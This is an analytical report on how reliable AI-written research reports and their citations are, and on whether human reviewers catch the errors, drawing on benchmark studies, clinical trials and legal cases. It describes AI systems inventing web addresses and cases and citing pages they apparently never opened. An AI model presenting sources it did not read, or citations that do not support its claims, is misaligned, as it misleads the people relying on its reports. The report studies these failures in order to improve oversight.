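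For peer review, a journal could plant flaws in papers and compare reviewers working alone with reviewers using an approved, confidential AI tool. It should record which flaws each group found and missed, because AI might help reviewers catch arithmetical errors but distract them from a bad research design. If so, a funder could lift its ban on AI for checking arithmetic but keep it for judging research design.

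For policy advice, a department could run a test in which officials get the same evidence with the options in different orders, or with one option missing. If their recommendations changed with the order, or if few noticed the missing option, officials should set the options before they use AI. The department should run the same test on briefings that people wrote, since the existing process may need the rule just as much.

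## Do the cited sources support the claims?

The five views rest partly on different assumptions about how often AI citations are right. If almost every cited source supported its sentence, a signer could check a few and rely on the rest, but if a third of them fail, somebody has to read every source that matters. Researchers have been measuring this since at least 2023, and tests since 2025 have produced results from 7% to 94% for different systems. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

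### Pages that don't exist

The simplest check is whether the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses in reports by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The reports answered 100 research tasks from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test written by specialists in 22 fields. When a page failed to load, Rao and colleagues searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the address as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it had none.

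Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the cited web addresses were dead, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of apparently invented addresses. In reports from OpenAI's deep research product, 10% of the addresses were dead, but readers can still check claims against archived copies for about two-thirds of those.

The archive is incomplete, so this method counts a real page as invented if nobody archived it before it disappeared. The true share of invented addresses could therefore be lower than 3% to 13%, although Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds. One of their reasons is that gaps in the archive could make invented addresses look stale, but they acknowledge in a footnote that gaps have the opposite effect. A system may also read a real page and copy its address wrongly.

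Rao and colleagues also gave three models questions written by experts in 32 fields and collected 168,021 web addresses, of which about 8% were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4% in mathematics and 17% in healthcare and medicine, so an average across subjects may be of little use to a doctor. All the models in both tests date from 2025 or earlier.

Software can fix much of this problem. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that tests addresses in roughly the same way, and let the three models use it to correct their citations on 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures in one of the paper's tables work out to 2.4% for GPT-5.1 rather than 0.6%, apparently because they include addresses that the model proposed and later dropped.

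The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. The researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser and found 11% dead. At that rate, Claude's reports would contain about two more dead links per 100 addresses. How well the tool works also depends on the model using it. GPT-5 nano, a small model, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

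A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. When officials corrected the "Make America Healthy Again" report, they kept the claims and found new sources for them. A model that replaces a dead link could make the same mistake. Rao and colleagues didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the sentences that cited them.

### Working links, unsupported sentences

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers directly tested whether cited pages support the claims in AI-written reports. They gave 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp to fourteen models, which worked as research agents with web search and were told to cite their sources. Software then split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to citations, fetched the cited pages and recorded whether each link worked. A language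 model judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

Eleven of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At least 94% of their links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the share of citations that passed the support test ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and was below 60% for nine of the eleven. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were on topic, yet only 48% of its citations passed. Someone who clicked on a few links and skimmed the pages would probably think the report was well sourced. The other three models, which anyone can download and run, produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions.

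Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations supported | Claude Opus 4.6: citations supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The share of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that a model is more likely to mix up facts from different pages when it has more material. If so, a user who asks for a more thorough search may get a report that needs more checking.

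The exact figures warrant caution for several reasons. The software applies a citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. For example, a paragraph on tutoring might have two sentences of background, followed by the result of a trial and a link to it. The software checks all three sentences against the linked page. If the page contains none of the background, the paragraph scores one out of three, although its only citation is accurate. The software also checks sentences against each page separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail twice.

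The judge gave a score of zero both when it was uncertain and when the page contradicted the sentence. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand to calibrate it, but don't report how often it was right. For the topic test, they gave it only the first 5,000 characters of each page. They don't mention a limit for the support test, but if they used the same one, the judge would have missed any evidence beyond that point.

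These choices mostly lower the scores, so the share of citations that support the statement they were meant for is probably higher than 39% to 77%. They may also affect the ranking, because they penalize a model that puts one citation at the end of each paragraph more than a model that cites every sentence.

The samples may also be small. The researchers report that one model produced cited reports for 83.3% of questions and another for 96.7%. Neither percentage is possible with 130 questions, but 25 and 29 out of 30 match them, so each model may have answered only 30 questions. The researchers don't give the number of citations at each search depth. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% in the main test, which is lower than its score at any depth in the table. GPT-5.4's decline with more searching is so large that it is probably real, but some of it could come from longer reports with more uncited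 sentences for the software to match.

### Why another test found 78% to 94%

Du and colleagues had reported much better results a year earlier in DeepResearch Bench. The cited page supported the statement 78% of the time for OpenAI's deep research product, 81% for Google's, 90% for Perplexity's and 94% for each of two Claude models with web search. Three other Perplexity models scored 39%, 49% and 74%, and every other system scored between 78% and 94%.

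No model appears in both tests, so the difference doesn't show that citations got worse. The two groups also measured different things.

| | Du and colleagues | Onweller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Research products and models with search, April–May 2025 | 14 later models, run as research agents |
| Questions | 100 research tasks | Drawn from those tasks and from BrowseComp |
| What they counted | Statements that a model matched to an address, with repeats merged | Every pairing of a sentence with a citation, including earlier uncited sentences |
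| What passed | A page with enough evidence for the statement | A page that supported the facts, numbers and dates; uncertain cases failed |
| Check on the judge | Agreed with people on 96% of supported and 92% of unsupported statements, in a sample of 100 | Manual review of 50 to 100 decisions, with no agreement rate |

Mistakes by the judge that Du and colleagues used explain little of the gap. If the judge made errors at the rates in that sample, the true figure for OpenAI's product would be about 80% instead of 78%.

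The choice of measure probably matters more. Hirsch and colleagues measured citations in two ways on the same reports, which an open-source system called AI-Q wrote in answer to 50 DeepResearch Bench questions. AI-Q scored 88% on citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentences. It scored only 65% on citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have adequate support. The same reports therefore look fairly dependable or quite poor depending on whether missing citations count as failures.

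In *DREAM* (2026), two open-source systems scored about 5 and 1 on a measure of citation integrity, mainly because they rarely cited anything. One of them, Tongyi Deep Research, still scored 55 for factual accuracy. Rao and colleagues cite another benchmark, DRACO, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Precision is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether a link will support the statement beside it. Recall is more useful to someone who signs the work, because she is also responsible for the uncited sentences. Even the higher scores leave a lot to check. Google's product produced about 111 supported citations per report, so at 81% precision a typical report would also have had about 25 that failed.

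Onweller and colleagues also argue that models that cite more are less accurate, and that citing selectively may work better. The earlier results don't show a simple trade-off, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 32 supported citations per task with 94% accuracy, while GPT-4.1 averaged four with 88%.

### Where the errors enter

When a citation fails, the claim may be invented, or it may be true but linked to the wrong source. To tell these apart, Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent in a system wrote with the material that agent had received. They called a sentence a hallucination if nothing the agent received fully supported it. The other errors were citation errors, in which an agent used material that arrived without a source, dropped the source from its own sentence, or cited only some of the sources it used.

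They traced errors in the final reports of three open-source systems on 20 questions.

| System | Sentences with adequate citations | Share of errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 59% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 29% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7% | 95% |

MS-Agent did far worse than AI-Q by the first measure. But if each failed sentence contained one error, about 13% of AI-Q's sentences contained hallucinations, compared with 8% of MS-Agent's. Many of MS-Agent's failures were faulty references, and some of its citations pointed to the system's internal notes instead of the source documents. A reader can't check a sentence with a faulty reference, but the sentence may well be true. Most of the failures from TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, were hallucinations.

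In AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final report came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles it. The research agents that supplied its notes made mistakes in 71% of their sampled sentences, compared with 31% for the orchestrator. Someone testing each agent separately might therefore have chosen to fix the research agents first, even though they caused fewer of the final report's errors.

In separate tests of AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation and replaced the research agents' notes with short extracts from the sources. Each change raised recall from about 65% to 70%, but these averages are uncertain by three to four percentage points, so some of the gain may be chance. The extracts also raised precision from 88% to 94%, which supports the case for keeping source passages attached to claims throughout the research.

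### Legal research tools

Lawyers often use specialist tools that retrieve cases from a legal database before answering. Magesh and colleagues tested leading tools of this kind in 2024 and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Retrieval alone did not make those tools dependable. But the products and the models behind them have since changed, so these rates are not an estimate of how often today's tools hallucinate.

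The databases can contain false sources too. In 2023 the judge in Mata attached one of the fake opinions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to his ruling as a warning. The companies that run Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, loaded the fake opinion's full text along with the ruling and added links to the cases it cited, some of which were also fake. Within days both companies removed the text and left only an image of the opinion.

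Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning on rulings that discuss invented cases and try not to link the false citations. They have sometimes linked a fake case to a real one with the same volume and page number, so a lawyer who clicked the link would reach a real judgment unrelated to the point it was cited for. Lexis plans to label each suspected falsehood as an invented citation, an invented case name on a real citation, an invented quotation or an invented ruling. Software that looks up only the volume and page number would miss all but the first of these.

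### Retracted and omitted sources

A citation can pass all of these tests even if a journal has retracted the source. Onweller and colleagues' method would give full marks to a link to a copy of a retracted trial with no retraction notice. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to look up each cited paper in a register of retractions. For court judgments, they could use Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, which list later cases that cite a decision.

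Omitted evidence is harder to measure because researchers first have to decide what a complete report would contain. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, used Wikipedia to decide this. They started from 48 articles and followed links for up to three steps to build maps of related subjects. They used these maps to make 144 research questions, each with a hidden list of about 300 connections that a report might cover. A language model then checked the reports against the lists.

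They scored breadth, which is how many of the main branches a report covers, and depth, which is how far it follows a chain of related facts. The overall score for each question is the geometric mean:

*S* = √(*B* × *D*)

A report with a breadth of 0.4 and a depth of 0.9 scores 0.6, lower than the 0.65 that an ordinary average of the two would give, so strength on one measure doesn't fully make up for weakness on the other.

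Huang and colleagues included models from summer 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 57%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% and OpenAI's older o3 Deep Research 49%, so a newer model doesn't always cover more. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also varied by subject. They scored 57% and 38% on questions about crime and law, and 56% and 54% on politics.

This doesn't mean that Claude Opus 5 left out 43% of the important evidence, because a good briefing would omit many of the 300 connections on purpose, and the scoring counted partial coverage of a connection as none. The lists also reflect what Wikipedia's editors chose to link, and following links is a poor way to find the four trials that contradict a claim about tutoring. An earlier Claude model built the questions and lists, which may have helped Claude Opus 5. When the researchers rebuilt part of the test with a model from another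 company, Claude Opus 5 averaged 40% on ten questions, down from 57% on the original versions, and still came first but with a smaller lead.

The test is better evidence that systems differ in what they leave out. Three human experts ranked a sample of reports in much the same order as the scores. A user could therefore run the same question through two systems and look at what only one of them found, though that wouldn't reveal anything both had missed.

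### A test that would settle the question

Huang and colleagues measured coverage, not whether the summer 2026 models' citations support their claims. The newest models Onweller and colleagues tested were from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. To decide how much oversight today's systems need, researchers would have to test the products lawyers, scientists and officials now use, on the kind of work those professionals do.

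How accurate citations need to be depends on how many claims a decision rests on. Suppose the minister's decision on tutoring rests on ten cited claims, and each citation fails independently of the others.

| Chance that each citation supports its claim | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|
| 77% (best result in Onweller and colleagues) | 7% |
| 94% (best result in Du and colleagues) | 54% |
| 99% | 90% |

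Light oversight of such a briefing therefore requires a product whose citations support their claims around 99% of the time. If testers checked 299 citations chosen at random and every one supported its claim, they could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. At ten minutes per citation, the check would take one person about 50 hours per product. A government or a large publisher could manage that, but would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

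People should read the saved pages in full and make the judgments, but they make mistakes too. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with doctoral-level expertise checked claims from AI research reports in their own fields. They were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims whose answers the researchers already knew. They had to decide whether a complex claim was true, which is harder than deciding whether a given page supports it. The testers should therefore judge only whether the page supports the claim. Two people should read each page, and the test should include some hidden examples with known answers to measure how often the testers are wrong.

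The judging rules in *CompareDR* (2026) offer a good model for the scoring. They separate whether the cited page supports a claim from whether the claim is true, allow a claim to be partly supported, and don't count a page that fails to load as a factual error. The testers should also count uncited sentences separately, report results for the claims that the conclusion depends on, and check whether each source is still valid. To find out whether more searching itself reduces support, they would have to vary the number of searches while keeping the reports the same length.

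They should run the same test on reports that people write to ordinary deadlines. Analysts misread sources too, and if 10% of their citations fail the test, an AI system with the same failure rate may need no more checking than the analysts do. If the AI system's rate is 30%, someone will have to read every source behind an important claim, whichever of the five views a court, journal or department adopts.

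## Do people find the errors when they check?

Human review catches errors only if the reviewer opens the sources and notices what is wrong. Every view that relies on a human reviewer assumes that she will do both. But an official could approve the tutoring briefing without opening any of the links, or she could open the trial, find "12%" on the page and never look for the results of the untutored pupils.

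### Why people accept wrong answers

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues seemed to make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about the information they had. It also cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

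*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more detailed experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 20% and 80%. The suggestions were wrong unusually often, and the radiologists might have been even less suspicious of a product that made fewer mistakes.

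Checking seems pointless when errors are rare. A lawyer who has opened 50 links and found a sound case each time has good reason to expect another, so she may look less carefully at the case that decides her argument. Fluent writing may also discourage checking, because a confident sentence looks much like a checked one. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. People also defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, so they are most likely to give up on the claims that most need checking.

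People miss more errors when they are short of time. An analyst with an hour to approve 100 citations has 36 seconds for each. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registration record of a medical trial, also lists as factors fatigue and the diffusion of responsibility, in which each person relies on somebody else to be careful. The Chicago Housing Authority case is an example of diffused responsibility.

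### How often people open the sources

In ordinary web searches, people almost never open the sources an AI summary cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with links that appears at the top of the results. Participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

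The 1% figure is probably a little low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources and collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. Many of these searches also needed no checking. A lawyer preparing a brief has much more reason to read the source than someone looking up when a shop closes.

In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied people doing something closer to professional research. They analysed logs of 258,935 queries made from February to August 2025 to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. In Asta's question-answering tool, users can click a citation to see excerpts from the paper. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% between a user's first and fourth queries. This is a relative increase (a rate of 10% would become 12.7%), and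 a click doesn't prove that the user read the excerpts. In Asta's paper-finding tool, clicks through to a paper's own page fell by 24% between the first and fourth queries. Haddad and colleagues think the list of papers already gave users enough context, but part of that context was an AI-written summary.

The AI system may not have opened the source either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that, depending on the test, OpenAI's Luna opened 9% to 19% of the links it cited and OpenAI's Sol opened 16% to 30%. Two Anthropic models fetched the full page for at most 3.5% of theirs. They may have read more than that, because Anthropic's search tool also returns page content in an encrypted form that the researchers could not inspect. Still, a user who opens a cited page could well see parts of it that the model did not.

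### Compulsory checkpoints

*Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system that uses language models to help with systematic reviews. Users must approve the search strategy, choose which papers to include and validate the final report. In October and November 2025, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes each and filled in a questionnaire.

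The 63 respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted the system's summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two (35%) chose 4 or 5, another 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. Those who gave higher ratings also tended to expect the system to save them more time.

This result comes from survey answers. Islam and colleagues did not record whether anyone skipped a check, and nobody completed a full review. They interpret a high rating as willingness to accept unverified work, but a person can trust a summary and still check it, particularly if her name will be on the review. Some people who gave low ratings might approve everything without checking when a deadline is close. Researchers gave high ratings less often than other participants (30% against 43.5%), but the sample was too small to show whether the difference was real.

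A more obvious weakness of the checkpoints is that a user can pass each one with a single confirmation. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort where an error would do the most harm, though they have not yet tested this. Before accepting the final report, for example, the user might have to open a cited source or check particular claims against the evidence.

### Doctors given wrong advice

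Researchers can test whether people notice errors by planting some. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six patients.

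*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

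The second group's scores combine three cases with flawed advice and three with sound advice, so they understate the harm from the flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the second group got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7). This isn't a detection rate, because some doctors may have avoided an error by never seeing it. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

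*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring detection, using errors that a system made by itself. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They answered alone, then saw the answer and sources of CORA, a retrieval system, and could change their own answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor kept the correct answer in 31 of these (65%).

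CORA also raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But they failed to catch the system's mistakes about a third of the time. Wrong advice can also be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations pushed accuracy well below the level they reached unaided.

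*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of software for reading lung tissue, reports a more reassuring figure. The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted its error in 12 where they would otherwise have been right. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the software was wrong. The first percentage matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but the second is closer to a measure of how well people catch errors. Even the 10% understates how often pathologists missed the software's mistakes, because it excludes cases in which they would have made the same mistake without it. They also had the tissue image in front of them, whereas the reader of an AI-written report has to find the evidence.

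These trials tested doctors, so their results may not apply to people who check citations. Confirming that a court case exists is easier than diagnosing a patient from a page of notes, but deciding whether the case supports a legal argument is more like a diagnosis. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), American public defenders said misleading summaries and misread cases were harder to detect than plain citation errors. One gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case, but a lawyer who reads the case will find that it does not support the answer.

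Court records can't show what share of fabricated citations lawyers catch, because nobody counts the ones they remove before filing. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations that lawyers had missed or ignored.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If people anchor on the machine's answer, one remedy is to make them commit to their own first, a kind of requirement psychologists call cognitive forcing. Islam and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI, although people rated such systems less useful than ones that let them act quickly.

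Chanda's doctors all answered before seeing CORA's answer but still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer from the start, so it is unclear whether doctors would have abandoned more if they had seen it first. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors given an AI's opinion did better than those using conventional resources, whether they saw it before or after giving their own.

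Someone checking a citation could adapt the method by reading the source before the claim. An analyst would write down what the tutoring trial found for tutored and untutored pupils before reading the briefing's sentence about it. The comparison missing from that sentence would then be hard to overlook. This doesn't help with claims that have no source, and it takes longer than confirming a number, so she would have to reserve it for the claims that matter most.

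### Showing the passage beside the claim

Showing the evidence next to each claim saves readers from having to search for it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that does this for transcripts of sworn testimony, which can run to hundreds of pages. In one example, a summary refers to a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The highlighted testimony confirms the amount but doesn't mention life insurance, so the software marks the citation as insufficient. Farzi and colleagues have not tested whether lawyers catch more errors with the prototype. They cite a 2021 study in which highlighting source text reduced legal experts' editing time and increased their trust, though more trust is an improvement only when the summary is accurate.

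Chanda and colleagues asked each doctor whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one source supported it. Seeing support helped when CORA was right. Doctors who had been wrong then switched to its answer 77% of the time if they saw support and 34% if they did not.

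The link could run in either direction, since a doctor already persuaded by an answer may rate its sources more generously. The numbers are also small. But the difference between 92% and 35% is large, and it fits with a study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, in which visual explanations did not remove the harm done by biased advice. Readers can spot an error when a passage plainly doesn't match the claim, but a passage that seems to match can make a wrong claim more convincing. A tool that displays only the sentence containing "12%" would mislead the minister's official in this way, so the excerpt should include the comparison group's result.

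### Warnings about doubtful answers

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice, which contained planted errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a percentage and a traffic-light colour. Each rating averaged the assessments of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

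This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random. But the true benefit could be anything from slight to large. Everyone in the trial received flawed advice, so the result doesn't show how much of the damage the warnings undid. It also doesn't separate the effect of the traffic lights from that of the general figure.

The method, like an automated claim checker, depends on the other models detecting the mistake. They may detect an error that somebody deliberately added to a sound recommendation more easily than a mistake they would make themselves. If all three models shared a mistake, it would get a green light, which would give the reader one more reason to accept it.

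### Planting errors to measure reviewers

An organisation can find out how good its reviewers are by planting false claims in the reports they check. Green similarly proposes testing people before they oversee algorithms. Suppose a department plants ten false claims in a batch of briefings, and the reviewer catches seven of them along with 14 genuine errors. If the genuine errors were as hard to spot as the planted ones, she found about 70% of them. The briefings would then have contained about 20 genuine errors (14 ÷ 0.7), and about six would remain.

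Ten planted errors are too few for a reliable estimate. A reviewer who catches seven of ten could have a true detection rate between 35% and 93%, which would leave between one and 26 real errors undetected. If reviewers caught 70 of 100, the range would narrow to 60% to 79%. The department should therefore combine results from many briefings rather than judge one analyst on a handful of claims.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers who catch every invented journal may still miss a real study cited for something it didn't find. People who know about the test will probably look harder, which improves the briefings but raises the measured detection rate above what an office without the test would achieve. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before a report reaches the minister.

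### Two readers

A second reader can catch what the first one missed. Suppose each catches 70% of errors and so misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they always miss the same errors, both will miss 30%, and the second reader adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each reader misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses.

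| Correlation (*r*) | Errors both readers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 30% |

Two analysts from the same office are unlikely to be independent, because they have similar training and both will find an obvious mismatch easier to see than a subtle one. The second analyst should work without seeing the first one's ticks, since she may defer to them as she would to a machine. The department could also have one analyst compare claims with passages and the other look for contrary studies. Analysts who look for different things can together miss less than the 9%.

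Shared responsibility can cancel the gain from a second reader. If each reader checks less carefully because she knows about the other, and so catches only 45% of the errors, two independent readers will together miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55), as many as one careful reader working alone.

A model could also serve as the second reader. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as a multi-step agent, reached a recall of 84.4%. If a person misses 30% of errors and the model 15.6%, and their misses are independent, only about 5% get past both. The real figure is probably higher, because all the models struggled with subtle errors, which the public defenders also found hard to detect. GPT-5's F1 score of 55.0% implies a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten of its warnings would be false alarms. A lawyer who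 investigates several false alarms in a row may start to ignore the warnings. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### A field study that would settle the matter

Evidence is missing on how well lawyers, scientists and officials find errors in their own jobs, over months, when errors are rare and other work is waiting. A government department, a law firm and a journal could each measure this with the AI-written reports they already receive. Researchers would plant one error in each report, of a kind that occurs in practice, such as an invented source, a wrong number, a real source that doesn't support the claim or a missing contrary study. The software would record which sources the reviewer opened and for how long. A separate team would check a sample of reports in full for errors that nobody had planted, and would remove the planted errors from every report before anyone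 used it.

The researchers would randomly assign reports to ordinary review, source-first review, review with passages shown beside each claim, review with warnings, or review by two independent readers. Another group of reviewers should get human-written reports with the same errors planted in them. If they missed as many errors, the problem would be careless reading in general rather than excessive trust in AI.

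The researchers would need about 290 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80%. In practice they would need more, because results from the same reviewer tend to be similar. With one error per report, the six groups would need at least 1,700 reports in total, which is feasible for a large department over a year or for several law firms together.

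The logs would matter as much as the detection rates because they would show whether reviewers opened the sources. If reviewers missed errors mainly because they never opened them, they would need more time or a stronger reason to look. If they opened the right page and still missed the error, more time might not help much, and a signature or certificate that only made reviewers open the sources would leave those errors in place.

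## Does checking cost less than the work it replaces?

The time a reviewer spends opening and reading sources reduces the time an AI system saves. If a full check takes as long as doing the research, only people who skip the check save time.

### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that as generative AI makes lawyers more efficient, their need to check its output by hand grows to match, so its net value to them is often negligible. He reasons that lawyers are responsible for everything they produce, but AI models don't understand whether a statement is true, and users usually can't see how a model reached its answer. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he doesn't think automated checkers remove the need for manual checking, because they may have the same two flaws.

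Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), and he has not timed any lawyers to test it. It is hard to dispute that important work needs more careful checking, but that doesn't mean the checking takes as long as the time saved. The time a lawyer needs to read a judgment depends on its length and difficulty, not on how quickly a program found it.

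*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article on the Canadian legal website Slaw, replies that lawyers already check everything, including memos from junior colleagues, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. It adds that many litigators don't read the cases they cite. AI may seem to create extra work for them, but they should have been reading those cases anyway.

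A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience disagreed in the comments. He pointed out that it can take a long time to confirm that an invented case doesn't exist, a problem lawyers who work from textbooks don't have. He also thought that what AI omits adds as much to the work of checking as what it includes.

According to Lotz and Wenzel, an AI search saves researchers time selecting papers but not reading them. If the researchers would have read the same papers anyway, the reading takes no extra time.

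### A model of the time saved

The time saved can be written as

*S* = *U* − *R* − *n* × *c*

where *U* is the time the work would take without AI, *R* is the time needed to run the tool, *n* is the number of claims to check and *c* is the time needed to check each one. Rasheed and colleagues' measure of audit effort is an estimate of *c*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a brief with 60 citations would take a lawyer 20 hours without AI: ten to read the cases and ten to find them and write. With AI, she spends one hour on instructions and running the tool. If she checks each citation for three minutes, checking takes three hours and she saves 16. At ten minutes each, checking takes ten hours, as long as reading the cases would have taken without AI, and she saves nine. She breaks even at 19 minutes per citation.

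Three minutes may be enough to confirm that a case exists and find a quotation in it, but it is seldom enough to read the judgment, which courts expect lawyers to do. The ten-minute figure is therefore more realistic, though long judgments will take longer.

The model leaves out the time needed to fix what the check finds. Suppose replacing each false citation takes 30 minutes, and a fresh search for cases the tool missed takes five hours.

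| Result of the check | Hours saved at 3 minutes each | Hours saved at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All citations sound | 16 | 9 |
| One false citation | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| 14 false citations | 9 | 2 |
| 14 false citations, plus a search for missing cases | 4 | −3 |

In this example, Yuvaraj's paradox appears only when the draft is poor and the lawyer also repeats much of the research. She might have to repeat it because, as Williams notes in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), nothing in a draft shows that a case is missing.

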